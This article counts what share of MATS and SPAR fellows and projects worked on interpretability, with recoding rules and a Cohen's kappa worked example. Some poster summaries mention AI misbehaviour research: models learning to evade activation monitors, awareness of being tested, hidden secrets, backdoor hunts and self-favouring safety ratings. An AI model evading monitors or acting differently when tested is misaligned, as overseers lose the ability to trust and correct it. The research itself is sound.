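Interests can also overlap. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, on the summer 2026 applications, warns that one person can appear in more than one total because applicants could select several tracks. If the 2024 form worked the same way, the chart shows how many people would consider interpretability, including many who would have preferred something else.

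Potential mentors' interests used to be a better guide to the interests of the mentors MATS accepted. Kidd wrote after summer 2023 that MATS had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so the mix of volunteers was close to the mix of mentors. By winter 2024–25, MATS was rejecting more than half of the people who applied to mentor. Interpretability researchers were 28% of that winter's applicants but only 18% of those accepted.

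## Counting projects in a catalogue: MATS, summer 2025

Readers can count the summer 2025 projects in MATS's catalogue, which lists 71 research posters, each in one of six tracks. Eleven posters are in the interpretability track, and they list 16 fellows, or 16% of the cohort's 98.

The 16% figure is based on MATS's own labels. Some of the 11 posters present work that doesn't examine a model's internals, and some posters in other tracks present work that does, so a second count based on the abstracts gives a different result.

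### Counting by MATS's labels

Counting the projects requires a spreadsheet with one row per poster and columns for the authors, mentor and track. Most of the work is removing duplicates.

1. List the posters only. The catalogue also has ten spotlight talks and six presentations from online sessions for remote fellows, but all 16 cover work that has a poster. Counting every entry would give 87 projects instead of 71.
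2. Match talks to posters by author, because titles change. Bruce Lee's talk was called "Training AI Agents to Self-Incriminate" and the poster "Training AI Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior". The titles of Benjamin Arnav and Yulong Lin's talk and poster have only the words "black box" in common.
3. Merge different forms of the same name. Four fellows appear under two forms, such as Eyon Jang and Yeonwoo Jang, or Winnie Xiao and Winnie X. A spreadsheet that treats these as different people finds 92 fellows across the talks and posters, when there are 88.
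4. Correct the track labels. One talk is under "Oversight & Conrol", which a spreadsheet would treat as a seventh track.
5. Count each fellow once. Bruce Lee is on two posters, both in oversight and control. A fellow with posters in two tracks would count as half a fellow in each.

Victor Gillioz and Ariana Azarbal, who shared a mentor, presented similar methods for making a model cheat less. Both methods generate the model's answers with one prompt and train it on them with another. They count as two projects because each had its own poster. Merging them would leave 70 projects and hardly change any share.

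The table gives the result.

| Track | Posters | Share of posters | Fellows | Share of 98 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 30% | 30 | 31% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 20% | 17 | 17% |
| Interpretability | 11 | 15% | 16 | 16% |
| Agency | 9 | 13% | 9 | 9% |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 11% | 8 | 8% |
| Security | 8 | 11% | 8 | 8% |
| Not named on any poster | – | – | 10 | 10% |
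| Total | 71 | 100% | 98 | 100% |

The posters in agency, governance and security each have one author. Five of the 11 interpretability posters have two, and four of those five come from Neel Nanda's stream, where fellows work in pairs. Nanda's stream therefore accounts for 36% of the interpretability posters but half of the interpretability fellows.

The project share (15%) and the fellow share (16%) are nearly equal only because the fellow share is calculated from all 98 fellows, including ten whom the catalogue doesn't name. Among the 88 named fellows, 18% worked on an interpretability poster.

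### The ten missing fellows

All 98 fellows should be in the catalogue, but ten names are missing. The call for applications (MATS, 2025) required every fellow to give a poster presentation, and MATS wrote afterwards that every fellow had contributed to the poster session. It doesn't explain the missing names. Some fellows may have left early, which MATS allows in some circumstances, or some entries may not list everyone who worked on the poster.

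The catalogue also lists only 45 of the 57 mentors, usually one per poster. Some of the other 12 may have co-supervised a listed project, and some may have supervised the missing fellows.

The share of fellows working on interpretability is between 16%, if none of the ten missing fellows did, and 27%, if all ten did. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because all eight of Nanda's fellows that summer are on posters, so the missing fellows come from other streams. In those streams, 8 of the 80 named fellows (10%) were in the interpretability track. At that rate, one of the ten missing fellows would be too, and the share would be 17%.

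### Why the talks are a poor sample

One of the ten spotlight talks, by Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan, was in the interpretability track. This 10% isn't comparable to the 52% of talks for winter 2023–24, because in summer 2025 MATS chose ten teams to speak based on the strength of the research plans they had written halfway through the program.

Ten talks are also too few to give a stable percentage, since one more on interpretability would have doubled the share. If MATS had drawn the ten at random from the 71 posters, the expected number on interpretability would have been 1.5.

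### What the interpretability label covers

MATS didn't publish the rule it used to assign posters to tracks. Its page for the cohort refers to a "five-track structure", but the catalogue has six tracks, and MATS described all six to applicants. It described the interpretability track as reverse-engineering networks from their weights, or finding and altering structures inside a model that correspond to goals or dangerous capabilities. Both require access to the model's internals.

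MATS assigned a track to each poster rather than to each mentor. Of the four posters Joe Benton supervised, it put one in evaluations, one in interpretability and two in oversight and control. For the previous cohort, MATS had sorted fellows by their mentor's track and found 23% in interpretability. Part of the fall from 23% to 16% could therefore come from the change of method.

The mentor may still have influenced some labels. All six posters supervised by Nanda or Arthur Conmy, who both work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, are in the interpretability track. One of the six studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its catalogue abstract describes only the use of "simple LLM scaffolds" to find problems with reward models.

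The finished paper, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), makes the method clear. The researchers used one language model to guess which features of an answer raise a reward model's score. They then used other models to rewrite answers with each feature added or removed, and compared the scores. One leading reward model often gave a higher score to an answer with extra spaces between the words. The method is black-box, meaning it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present it as a contribution to "automated interpretability", and it can count as interpretability under a definition that allows any method.

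### Rules for recoding the posters

Recoding means ignoring MATS's labels and classifying each poster from its abstract. The rules must be definite enough that someone else could apply them and get the same answer. Two sets of rules are useful here, one narrow and one wide.

- **Narrow:** count a poster if its main aim is to find out how a model represents or computes something, and if at least one main finding comes from the model's weights or activations.
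- **Wide:** count every poster that MATS labelled as interpretability. Add any other poster whose abstract describes reading or altering weights or activations in order to study or change a model's behaviour.

The wide rule uses MATS's label for black-box work because "explaining behaviour by any method" has no clear limit and could include several evaluations posters. For example, Julius Steen investigated what makes models aware that someone is testing them, and Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins found that models rate their own actions as safer than identical actions from another source.

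The last words of the wide rule exclude security projects that deal with a model's internals as something to protect. In one, Roy Rinberg studied how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights out of a data centre. In another, Amir Nuriyev studied how a chip's power use can reveal which parts of a model are active.

A project counts as not using internals if its abstract doesn't mention them. Charlie Westphal's poster on how neural networks generalise, for instance, is outside both counts because its one-sentence abstract mentions only an "information-theoretic approach". If a project in the interpretability track has an unclear abstract, it can be classified from a later paper by the same fellows. Checking papers only for that track may make the wide share slightly too low.

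### Posters that move

Six posters, by eight fellows, count as interpretability under both rules and MATS's label. The ten posters in the next table count under only one or two of the three.

| Poster | Fellows | MATS's track | Narrow | Labelled | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model biases | 1 | Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chunky post-training | 2 | Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
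| Secret knowledge | 1 | Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | 2 | Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders for data | 2 | Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representation of self | 1 | Evaluations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faithfulness of reasoning | 1 | Evaluations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evading activation monitors | 1 | Oversight and control | No | No | Yes |
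| Gradient routing | 1 | Oversight and control | No | No | Yes |
| Weight steering | 1 | Oversight and control | No | No | Yes |

#### Posters that leave under the narrow rule

The reward model poster and the one on "chunky" post-training both fail the narrow rule because they have no evidence from internals. The second poster's abstract could mislead a coder because it describes a study of how models classify a prompt by the training dataset it resembles, which sounds like a question about internals.

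In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures using only the models' answers, then traced some of them to patterns in the training data without examining activations. One model, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The paper came out about half a year after the symposium, so the fellows may have used different methods in the summer.

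Bartosz Cywiński's poster on secret knowledge is the hardest to classify. Cywiński trained models to keep a secret and then compared black-box and white-box ways of extracting it (white-box methods use the model's internals). *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that the white-box techniques consistently improved on a baseline that used only inputs and outputs, but were less successful than other attacks in one comparison. The poster doesn't meet the narrow rule because it aims to learn what a model knows, not how the model stores or uses that knowledge. A coder who found this distinction too fine would add one poster and one fellow to the count.

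Two of Nanda's posters use a model's internals for something other than explaining the model. Andrew Qin and Tim Hua altered activations so that a model would behave during a test as it does in normal use. Lily Sun and Nick Jiang used one model's internals, read through sparse autoencoders, to analyse collections of text. The resulting paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), presents the method as a toolkit for data analysis, and its examples include differences between Grok-4's answers and those of other models.

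#### Posters that stay

Macar and Bogdan's search for the key sentences in written reasoning stays in the narrow count although part of it is black-box. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used three methods:

- They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, and compared the final answers. This needs no access to internals.
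- They looked for attention heads (the parts of a network that determine which earlier words it draws on) that concentrate on a few sentences.
- They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence.

The second and third methods examine the network directly. A stricter rule that excluded any project with a black-box part would remove this poster and its two fellows from the count.

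The other five are easier to classify. Christina Lu's poster on personas led to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which links a chatbot's usual character to one direction in its activations. Jake Ward showed in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) that a very small change to a model's weights can recover 73–90% of the benefit of training it to reason, and that the activations of this change correspond to recognisable concepts. Oliver Daniels trained decoders to turn activations into explanations, and Aashiq Muhamed studied which internal features a model reuses when it learns to reason. Anna Soligo and Ed Turner investigated why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave generally.

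#### Posters that enter from other tracks

The catalogue lists Benjamin Sturgeon's poster under evaluations, but its subject is how a model represents itself. Sturgeon used probing (training a simple classifier on the model's activations) and steering (adding a chosen direction to them). The steering measurably changed how often the model referred to itself. The poster meets both parts of the narrow rule.

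Jiachen Zhao's poster, also in evaluations, is about whether a model relies on each step of the reasoning it writes down. Zhao proposed two tests and found a "don't-think" direction that makes a model ignore a step. The poster counts as interpretability because the direction involves the model's internals, though the tests may not. One question from Zhao's online session, about how consistent the direction is across the model's layers, supports this.

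The last three posters are in oversight and control. They count only under the wide rule because they work with model internals but their main purpose is to monitor or control the model. Alex Terre showed that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Krishna Patel confined a model's knowledge of French to chosen parts of the network during training, as a test for doing the same with dangerous knowledge. Constanza Fierro compared a model's weights before and after further training, to detect harmful changes and to steer behaviour by adding or subtracting the differences.

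### Three shares for the same cohort

| Count | Posters | Project share | Fellows | Fellow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 | 11% | 10 | 10% |
| Labelled | 11 | 15% | 16 | 16% |
| Wide | 16 | 23% | 21 | 21% |

The wide fellow share is about twice the narrow one. The narrow count includes only six of the 11 labelled posters, along with two that MATS placed elsewhere, so the labelled share isn't a midpoint between the other two.

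The 16% figure is the best one to compare with other cohorts. It comes from a count with one label per project, as the reported shares for earlier cohorts seem to, and anyone can reproduce it without judging abstracts. The 21% is an upper figure for that comparison, and the 10% should be compared only with other narrow shares.

The share has fallen from 44% in winter 2023–24 whichever rule is used. Even adding all ten missing fellows to the wide count gives 31 of 98, or 32%.

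The catalogue can also put a fellow in the wrong category. It lists Allison Qi on a poster in oversight and control, but Qi is the second author of the paper by Murray and colleagues, with MATS as one of two affiliations. If Qi was already working on that project in the summer, multi-label coding would raise the labelled share to 17 of 98 fellows (17%).

Mentor shares are harder to calculate. Seven of the 45 named mentors (16%) supervised at least one interpretability poster, but Benton and Xuandong Zhao also supervised posters in other tracks. The other five, or 11% of all named mentors, supervised only interpretability posters.

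### Testing the count with a second coder

The narrow and wide shares depend on judgements that another reader might make differently. McHugh notes in *Interrater reliability* that data collectors seldom agree perfectly, and that confidence in a result depends partly on how much they disagree. The usual test is to have a second person code the same posters and measure the agreement.

The second coder should receive the written rules and the abstracts, without MATS's tracks, the mentors' names or the first coder's answers. Knowing that a poster came from Nanda's stream would tempt the coder to label it "interpretability". The coders should calculate their agreement before they discuss any poster. They can then settle the disputed cases and publish the final list with the original level of agreement.

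Comparing the two coders' shares is not enough to show whether they agree, because each could find 11 interpretability posters and choose entirely different ones. The percentage of posters on which they agree is also misleading. Most posters are plainly not about interpretability, so two people who guessed "no" most of the time would agree often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The formula, as in the University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)*, is:

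κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) ÷ (1 − Pr(e))

Pr(a) is the proportion of items on which the coders agree. Pr(e) is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0 or less.

The following example is invented. Two coders classify the 71 posters as interpretability or not:

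| Invented data | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 59 | 71 |

The calculation has three steps.

1. The coders agree on 9 + 57 = 66 posters, so Pr(a) = 66 ÷ 71 = 0.930.
2. The chance that both say yes is (11 ÷ 71) × (12 ÷ 71) = 0.026, and the chance that both say no is (60 ÷ 71) × (59 ÷ 71) = 0.702. Together, Pr(e) = 0.728.
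3. Kappa is (0.930 − 0.728) ÷ (1 − 0.728) = 0.74.

The coders agree on 93% of the posters, compared with the 73% expected by chance. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is about three quarters.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each coder picks 11 posters as interpretability, with no overlap. Both report a share of 15%, and they agree on 49 of the 71 posters (69%), all ones that neither picked. Kappa is −0.18, which is worse than chance.

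Social Science Statistics warns that kappa tends to be low when one category is much more common than the other, even if the coders agree on nearly everything. This affects the narrow rule more than the labelled count because the narrow rule admits fewer posters. If two coders found 8 and 9 narrow posters, with 6 in common, they would again agree on 66 of 71, but kappa would be 0.67 instead of 0.74. The coders should therefore publish the full two-by-two table so readers can see both the agreement and the imbalance.

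Kappa also requires exactly two coders and categories that don't overlap. It works for MATS's six tracks, since each poster belongs to only one. For multi-label coding, the coders can calculate a separate kappa for each area, treating each as a yes-or-no question. Three or more coders need a different statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa.

Kappa can also compare two sets of rules, though it then measures how far the rules differ, not how reliably people apply them. MATS's labels and the narrow recoding agree on 64 of the 71 posters, with 6 included by both and 58 left out by both. Kappa is 0.58, so the narrow and labelled shares describe noticeably different sets of projects even where the percentages are only a few points apart.

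## Counting from mentor and stream lists: the 2022 and 2026 cohorts

MATS does not appear to have published a subject breakdown or a project catalogue for any of its 2022 or 2026 cohorts. The best remaining record for most of them is the list of mentors or streams. Counting from such a list takes more judgement than counting posters and gives a range rather than a single share.

### How to count from a list

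1. Save the list with its date, then correct it from later documents by adding mentors who joined late and removing those who withdrew.
2. Combine mentors who share a stream, since they also share its fellows.
3. Classify each stream as interpretability, mixed or other, from the description published for that cohort. A mentor's reputation is a poor substitute. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in winter 2022–23, published work on mechanistic interpretability and founded the non-profit Apollo Research. But Apollo's monitoring stream, as MATS described it in November 2026, builds black-box monitors.
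4. Weight each stream by its number of fellows, if known.
5. Calculate a low share from the interpretability streams alone and a high share that adds the mixed ones.

If the number of fellows per stream is unknown, earlier cohorts give a rough way to convert mentor share into fellow share. Interpretability had 44% of fellows and at least 39% of mentors in winter 2023–24, 23% and 18% in winter 2024–25, and 16% of both in summer 2025. The fellow share was about 1.0 to 1.3 times the mentor share. Multiplying the low estimate of the mentor share by 1.0 and the high estimate by 1.3 gives a plausible range for fellows, though one unusually large stream could put the true figure outside it.

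### The 2021–22 trial and summer 2022

Evan Hubinger was the only mentor in the 2021–22 trial, so the share of mentors working on interpretability could only be 0% or 100%. According to SERI MATS, as the program was then called, each participant finished by explaining and expanding an earlier piece of research that Hubinger had picked. A useful count would need a list of those pieces and who wrote about them. The trial is best left out of any series of cohort counts.

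The summer 2022 SERI MATS cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors. The call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, names only six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Some of these six may have left, because the program allowed mentors to leave at any time.

The call doesn't describe the six mentors' streams. None of the six was known mainly for interpretability in 2022, so the low count is zero. Hubinger is a mixed case because he had written about interpretability as a way to detect deceptive models. A post on "auditing games for high-level interpretability" links back to the call and probably came from one of the fellows. Counting both Hubinger and the unnamed seventh mentor gives a high share of 2 of 7, or 29%. The range for fellows is 0% to 37%.

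The cohort's two listed papers suggest that the true share was above zero. One is about strings of text that make GPT models behave strangely, and the other reverse-engineers small networks that have learned a mathematical operation. MATS credits them to three fellows, or 10% of the cohort. But Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on small networks, isn't among the six named mentors. Nanda may have been the seventh, or the work may have begun later, since Nanda mentored in the next cohort.

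### Winter 2022–23

This cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. The October 2022 call for applications from SERI MATS also lists 17 mentors, but they can't be exactly the same people, because the summer 2023 retrospective includes Lee Sharkey among ten mentors returning from the winter, and he isn't in the call.

Adding Sharkey gives 18 names for 17 mentors. One person may have withdrawn, or MATS may have counted two people as one. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded the company Aligned AI, are a likely pair.

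The missing name matters because Sharkey worked on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda is the only mentor in the call who is clearly in that field, which gives 1 of 17, or 6%. Correcting the list raises the share to 2 of 17, or 12%.

Two more mentors are mixed cases. Alex Turner supervised the maze study and also worked on steering models through their activations. Hubinger is mixed for the same reason as in the summer. Including both brings the mentor share to 4 of 17, or 24%.

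The range for fellows is therefore 12% to 31%, or about 7 to 18 people. The number of fellows per mentor is missing, and it could affect the share a lot. If Nanda already had ten fellows, as in the following winter, and Sharkey had the average of 3.4, their two streams alone would have made up 23% of the cohort. People could also apply with their own research agenda, independent of any mentor, and a mentor list would miss any who were accepted.

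The papers that MATS lists for the cohort are a partial check:

- Two of the eight are clearly on mechanistic interpretability. They are the maze study and "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", which looks for individual neurons that respond to particular features of a text.
- Two more are on steering, and count only under a wide rule that admits any work on a model's internals.
- The other four, on subjects such as lie detection and flattery by chatbots, don't count under either rule.

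Four of the eight papers are about internals and count under the wide rule, but the number of fellows is more useful. The eight papers name 15 fellows, nine of whom worked on those four. These nine are 16% of the cohort, which is a minimum under the wide rule if they all did this work during the program.

Some of these fellows probably didn't do the listed work during the program. "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" uses a model that Meta released in July 2023, after the winter program in Berkeley ended in February. Without that paper, the minimum is five fellows, or 9%. MATS also names Jesse Hoogland, who developed the developmental interpretability agenda, as a notable member of the cohort. Hoogland has no paper on the list, and the description may refer to work done after the program.

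### Winter 2026: names without descriptions

In summer 2025, MATS published a list of 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026. The list has no stream descriptions or numbers of fellows, so a reader has to look up the mentors' research to classify them. This makes the count from this list the least reliable of the 2026 counts.

Seven of the 46 work mainly on interpretability:

- Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Lee Sharkey work on mechanistic interpretability.
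- Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland work on developmental interpretability.
- Adam Shai and Paul Riechers study how networks represent the process that generated their training data.

Six other mentors are mixed cases: Alex Turner, Alex Cloud, Nina Panickssery, Samuel Marks, Erik Jenner and Roland Zimmermann. All six have published research on model internals, but a fellow could easily have worked with any of them on something else.

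Between 7 of the 46 mentors (15%) and 13 of the 46 (28%) worked on interpretability. The share could be lower if counted by stream, since some mentors may have shared one. Murfet and Hoogland ran a joint stream the following summer, as did Shai and Riechers. If both pairs also did so in winter, and every other mentor worked alone, the lower count becomes 5 interpretability streams out of 44 (11%).

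Interpretability's share of fellows is between roughly 11% and 37%. That range is too wide to tell whether the share rose or fell from 16% in summer 2025. It would narrow considerably if MATS published the number of fellows in each stream.

### The missing interpretability track

MATS has no interpretability track in 2026 and places most of its interpretability streams in the Empirical track. It defines that track by its method, running machine-learning experiments, and lists interpretability among the track's subjects, along with AI control, evaluations, robustness and others.

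The figures for the new tracks are therefore of little use for counting interpretability fellows. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 107 of the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 had selected the Empirical track, so most of the cohort falls into one undivided category.

The selections overlap as well. The 126 people made 186 of them across the five application tracks, including 36 for Theory.

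Counting only the Empirical track would miss some interpretability work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, is looking for a theoretical way to explain mechanistically what neural networks do. That fits the definition of interpretability, but MATS's latest list puts ARC's stream only under Theory.

### Summer 2026: a grouping made for another purpose

For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The best evidence on their subjects comes from the analysis of that round's applications, which MATS produced in May 2026, before the program began. To find out whether different kinds of stream wanted different applicants, MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 streams open to Empirical applicants into groups:

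| Group | Streams | Applicants ranked by the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 60 |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 59 |
| Empirical interpretability | 8 | 41 |
| Security | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 4 |

The group counts add up to 35 because Team Shard is counted in both interpretability and control. The groups leave out Nanda, who selects fellows separately, and three mentors who had dropped out. One of the three was Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whose stream had been in interpretability in earlier cohorts, so a count from the original list would have included a stream with no fellows.

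#### The share of streams

The eight interpretability streams and Nanda's make nine. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 46 streams of all kinds. Removing Garriga-Alonso's and adding Nanda's and the megastream brings the total to 47, so 9 of 47 streams, or 19%, were on interpretability.

Four of the remaining streams, including those of the AI Futures Project and Forethought, ranked no applicants. If they took no fellows, the share is 9 of 43, or 21%. The share of mentors can't be calculated, because the analysis doesn't match the 100 announced mentors to streams.

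#### From streams to fellows

Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made offers to about two thirds of them, so the rankings roughly show where the places went. The interpretability group ranked 41 (22%) of the 189 applicants ranked by at least one stream.

Nanda's stream has to be added separately, and its size isn't known. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, only some of whom would continue to MATS. Counting all 32 as fellows would make Nanda's stream more than a quarter of the cohort.

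MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of Nanda's trainees in the regular application process, 13 of whom were offered a place or put on the waiting list. We can't determine the size of the stream from those 13 either, because other mentors may have wanted some of them. Conmy, for instance, had planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda couldn't take.

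Assume that Nanda took eight fellows, as in summer 2025. The calculation is then:

1. The other streams had 120 − 8 = 112 places.
2. If interpretability's share of those places matched its share of ranked applicants, it had 22% of 112, or about 24 fellows.
3. Adding Nanda's eight gives 32 of 120, or 27%.

Excluding Team Shard could lower the estimate from 27% to 21%. Team Shard ranked 12 applicants, so at least 29 of the group's 41 were ranked by another interpretability stream. Using 29 instead of 41 gives 25 of 120 fellows. If Nanda took 13 fellows instead of eight, the 27% would become 30%.

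The range of 21% to 27% depends on the assumption that streams ranked people in proportion to their places. Streams varied widely in how many people they ranked. One mentor, Jeff Alstott, ranked about 25, far more than one stream is likely to have taken. The number of fellows is also uncertain, because MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 108 people who had accepted offers by May, not 120.

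The range is best compared with the 23% for winter 2024–25, which is also based on classifying fellows by their mentor. It doesn't show a rise from the 16% for summer 2025, because that figure is based on posters that MATS labelled one by one.

### The megastream

The range also leaves out any interpretability work in the megastream, whose fellows get their projects only after the program starts. MATS lists "model internals" as one of its research areas but doesn't say how many projects each area will have.

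Looking up the mentors doesn't solve the problem. The person who pitches a project becomes its main mentor if fellows choose it, so many of the people who pitch may end up with no fellows. Some projects also have co-mentors, who may work in a different field from the main mentor.

The uncertainty depends on how many fellows the megastream takes. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* includes six applicants ranked by the "Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream". Six fellows would be 5% of a cohort of 120, so the interpretability share would be 5 percentage points higher if all of them worked on interpretability than if none did. The stream may have been larger, since it also used a separate take-home test. With 20 fellows, the difference would be 17 points.

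Neither extreme is likely. Joe Benton, a researcher at Anthropic, supervised four summer 2025 posters, one of which was in interpretability. If a quarter of 20 megastream fellows worked on interpretability, they would add about 4 percentage points. But four posters are too few to give a reliable rate, and the projects pitched change with each cohort.

Until there is a project list, the megastream's fellows should stay in the total as a separate category, "subject unknown". Removing them would mean assuming that they had the same mix of subjects as everyone else.

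### Interpretability without looking inside the model

A stream's label is informative only if its meaning stays the same, and the meaning of "interpretability" has widened. In his earlier stream description, Nanda sought a rigorous understanding of a model's internals. The 2026 description on MATS's summer page calls the approach "pragmatic". Fellows may study the internals in depth or use simpler black-box methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and changing parts of it, whichever suits the problem.

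The aims have also widened. One example in the description is using interpretability to stop models from detecting that they are being tested, which changes the model instead of explaining it. Conmy's stream compares interpretability techniques with other methods on safety problems, so a project there could find that a black-box method works better.

Coding by name counts every fellow in such a stream as an interpretability fellow, while coding by method applies the narrow rule from the summer 2025 poster count. The two would have given the same answer for most of Nanda's earlier fellows, but they no longer do. In summer 2025, the narrow rule excluded two of his stream's four posters, which represented four of its eight fellows.

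Applying the same rate to summer 2026 removes four of Nanda's assumed eight fellows. But coding by method also adds people whose streams aren't labeled interpretability. The clearest case is ARC's stream, which ranked six applicants. If the same share of ranked applicants became fellows as before, that adds about four fellows.

| Coding of summer 2026 | Without Team Shard | With Team Shard |
|---|---|---|
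| By name: MATS's group and all of Nanda's stream | 21% | 27% |
| By method: half of Nanda's stream | 18% | 24% |
| By method, with ARC added | 21% | 27% |

The two changes happen to cancel out, so the top and bottom rows show the same share even though they count different people. Murfet and Hoogland's stream may be missing from MATS's group, and including it would add about 3 or 4 points to every row. Some fellows in the group's other streams may have used only black-box methods, which would lower the share in the two rows coded by method.

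Coding by name is more practical for comparisons with older cohorts, because the records for winter 2024–25 and earlier seldom show a project's method. But the share coded by name could stay steady while work on model internals falls, so a report on any cohort from 2025 onwards should state whether it counts black-box projects as interpretability.

### Autumn 2026 and the list that followed

MATS's first autumn cohort ended on December 4, 2026. MATS added two tracks for it, Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building. MATS published the summer 2025 catalogue 18 days after that cohort's symposium, so any autumn catalogue may still be a few weeks away.

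The partial stream list available for now includes eight descriptions from MATS. Three are on biosecurity, and the others include AI forecasting, cybersecurity benchmarks and the science of scheming. Only ARC's is clearly about explaining neural networks. Another is for the "Anthropic Stream", whose description is nearly the same as the megastream's and which also assigns projects from week two. The eight aren't a random sample of the streams, so one in eight is not a usable estimate of interpretability's share.

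MATS's page for the Empirical track isn't a reliable way to fill the gap, because MATS reuses the page for each cohort. In May it included Nanda's and Conmy's streams. By November it listed different streams, several of which match names on the winter 2027 list, but it still gave the autumn dates. Anyone who copied the November version would assign the next cohort's streams to the autumn cohort.

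The winter 2027 list is more complete. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the streams in all seven tracks. It has 82 entries, but many streams appear in more than one track, so there are 62 distinct streams.

Five of the 62 (8%) are clearly in interpretability: Nanda, Joshua Engels, Riechers and Shai, ARC, and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Team Shard is mixed, and so is Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali's stream, which appears to use simplified models to explain what happens in training. Including both raises the share to 11%.

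These figures aren't comparable with the 19% of streams for summer 2026, which relied on MATS's own grouping. Seven of the 47 summer streams, or 15%, are clear cases when classified by the same standard as the winter ones. Conmy, Sharkey, and Murfet and Hoogland were on the summer list but aren't on the winter one, and Engels is new.

The new tracks explain only a small part of the fall from 15% to 8%. Without the nine biosecurity streams and the three that are only in Founding & Field-Building, the winter share would be 5 of 50, or 10%. The share of fellows working on interpretability could differ from the share of streams, since the list doesn't include stream sizes and Nanda's stream has usually been one of the largest.

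## Counting other programs: SPAR, LASR and similar fellowships

SPAR's project lists allow a count for three rounds. Interpretability was the main subject of 36% of projects in spring 2023, 30% in spring 2025 and 11% in spring 2026. These shares use the broad definition and one label per project. LASR's cohorts are much smaller, with about five teams each, so one project can change the share by about 20 percentage points.

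### SPAR's first round, spring 2023

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) first ran SPAR in spring 2023, with 12 supervisors and 38 fellows. Its retrospective (BASIS, 2023) lists 11 projects by title. Three are plainly on interpretability. They cover how networks represent sparse features, "truthlike features" in language models, and consistent representations of truth.

A fourth interpretability project is harder to spot because its title, "Literature Review on Abstractions of Computations", sounds like theoretical computer science. Erik Jenner supervised it, and the resulting write-up compares causal scrubbing with related methods for testing a proposed explanation of what a network computes. Including it gives 4 of 11 projects, or 36%.

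Marius Hobbhahn's project was an "auditing game" in which fellows looked for backdoors in small models. It would count as a fifth interpretability project if they searched the models' internals, which would raise the share from 36% to 45%. Another project was open-source software engineering meant to build the fellows' skills, and leaving it out of the total would raise the share from 36% to 40%. BASIS doesn't report how many fellows each project had, so the share of fellows who worked on interpretability in this round is unknown.

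### Spring 2025: projects and fellows

For its online Demo Day in May 2025, SPAR listed 43 projects with the names of their mentors and mentees (SPAR's term for fellows). The list has no abstracts, but judging by their titles, 13 projects (30%) are on interpretability, including "Mech Interp for Robots" and "Interpreting In-Context Learning".

Six more are borderline, and counting them all would raise the share to 44%. Three are on compact proofs, gradient routing and mechanistic anomaly detection, which fell outside interpretability in the MATS counts when each project had only one label. The other three have titles too vague to classify. "Toy Models of Deep Data Structure", for example, could be about what networks learn or about the data itself.

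Two of the 13 entries probably each cover several projects. Curt Tigges supervised four fellows on "Various mechanistic interpretability projects", and Andy Arditi supervised three on a similar mix that included adversarial robustness. If each of these seven fellows had a separate interpretability project, interpretability would account for 18 of 48 projects, or 38%.

The share of fellows who worked on interpretability is slightly lower than the share of projects. The list has 178 places, but 12 people hold more than one, so there are 165 different fellows. Forty-five of them (27%) worked on at least one of the 13 interpretability projects. Eight of the 45 also worked on something else. Luc Chartier, for instance, was on one interpretability project and two on AI hardware security. Splitting each person's count equally among their projects lowers the share of fellows to 25%.

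Two large teams account for most of the difference between the project share and the fellow share. A project on value alignment in collective intelligence had 24 fellows, and one on systemic economic risks had 17. Without them, interpretability would have 34% of the places.

### Spring 2026: several labels per project

SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue lists 137 projects, each with one or more labels. Nineteen (14%) are labelled "Mechanistic interpretability". Six others are labelled "Developmental interpretability", which brings the interpretability total to 25 (18%).

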